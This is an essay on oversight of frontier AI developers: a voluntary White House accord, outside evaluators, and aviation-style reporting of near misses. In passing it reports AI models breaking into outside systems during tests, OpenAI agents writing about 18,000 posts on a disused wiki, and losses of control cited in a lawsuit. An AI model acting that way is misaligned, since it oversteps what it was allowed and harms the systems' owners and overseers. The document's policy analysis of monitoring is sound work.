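On 29 September 2026, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), they promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord also provides for a board committee, and an auditor who reported to it could supply what Boeing's directors lacked.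 But nobody can enforce the accord in court, and a company can choose an evaluator with a narrow task and still claim to have kept its promise. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI cites its four assessors as support for its commitments under the accord.

### Learning from near misses

Airlines found a way to share reports of near misses after a fatal crash. On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly avoided crashing. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

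The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by funding the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send confidential reports to NASA, which removes their names before sharing what it has learned. People have less to fear from reporting to NASA because it doesn't regulate airlines. The FAA also agreed not to use the reports to punish people, except for accidents and crimes. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, even if the FAA finds out about it another way.

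The reports can reveal that a problem exists but not how common it is, because nobody knows how many people keep quiet. AI companies could have benefited from a similar reporting system in 2026, when models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all broke into outside systems during tests. If one company had noticed its problem and reported it early, executives at the others would have had a reason to check their own logs.

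*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI developers tell governments, independent experts and each other about near misses as well as actual harm. Only developers that contribute would receive the others' reports, which gives each of them a reason to take part. Confidentiality would be harder to maintain than in aviation, where thousands of pilots might have made a particular mistake. Few companies would be able to cause an unusual AI incident, so a description of it could easily identify the one responsible.

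OpenAI's disclosure deadlines of September 2026 are a voluntary step in this direction. They could inform executives as well as the public, because someone senior would have to decide within days whether an incident qualifies. But OpenAI still decides when an incident is ready to disclose, and it can change the deadlines. Johnston told Fortune (2026) that expanding the law would be a more durable solution.

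If a Reuters report is right, an earlier incident shows why a public deadline might be needed even when executives are well informed. OpenAI's agents had written about 18,000 posts on a disused German-language wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites the Reuters report, which says the company's leaders knew about this for weeks and kept it hidden while they dealt with the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said it had treated the posts as another case of misalignment like those it had already shared, and that its legal team had not discouraged an investigation.

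### Objections to letting outsiders in

AI companies worry that outsiders will leak secrets that could help attackers or rivals. Reuters reports that the companies discussed having employees watch embedded evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. The worry is reasonable. In August 2026, the evaluator METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public AI models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

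Anthropic's terms deal with some of this by withholding the model's architecture and keeping the embedded team's work separate from METR's other projects. Redactions can protect the rest, as long as evaluators are allowed to tell readers when a redaction weakens their conclusions. The objection also applies mainly to publication. Executives and directors are already entitled to the company's secrets, so an evaluator can give them a full report even when the public gets a shorter one.

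Evaluators who depend on a company for access may be too gentle with it. Paying them from a central fund would remove one source of pressure, as in Gujarat, but it would not have changed the compromises METR made in its pilot. METR needed the companies to let it in, and it already has other funding, including about $71 million in new commitments in the six months to August 2026. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. One important difference is that a bank can't ask its examiners to leave. A legal right of access would give AI evaluators similar security, though legislators would first have to decide who qualifies. Until then, evaluators' right to report what a company refused to show them is a useful substitute, because a long list of refusals would worry an attentive director.

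Lawyers may also object that a company creates evidence against itself by looking for problems. California's lawsuit against OpenAI cites losses of control that the company had reported to investigators, which it could not have done if it had not recorded them. Executives at other companies may conclude that it is safer not to ask. Research on disclosure supports this worry, because a duty to report results can discourage people from running tests.

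Aviation protects people who report honest mistakes while still investigating crashes. AI law could similarly reduce penalties for companies that find and promptly disclose near misses, and require companies to look for them so that ignorance is no defence. Such protection may let a careless company off lightly, and it should probably not extend to executives who knew of a danger and ignored it. Failing to look for dangers also carries legal risks. Boeing's shareholders, for example, sued its directors for having no system to monitor safety.
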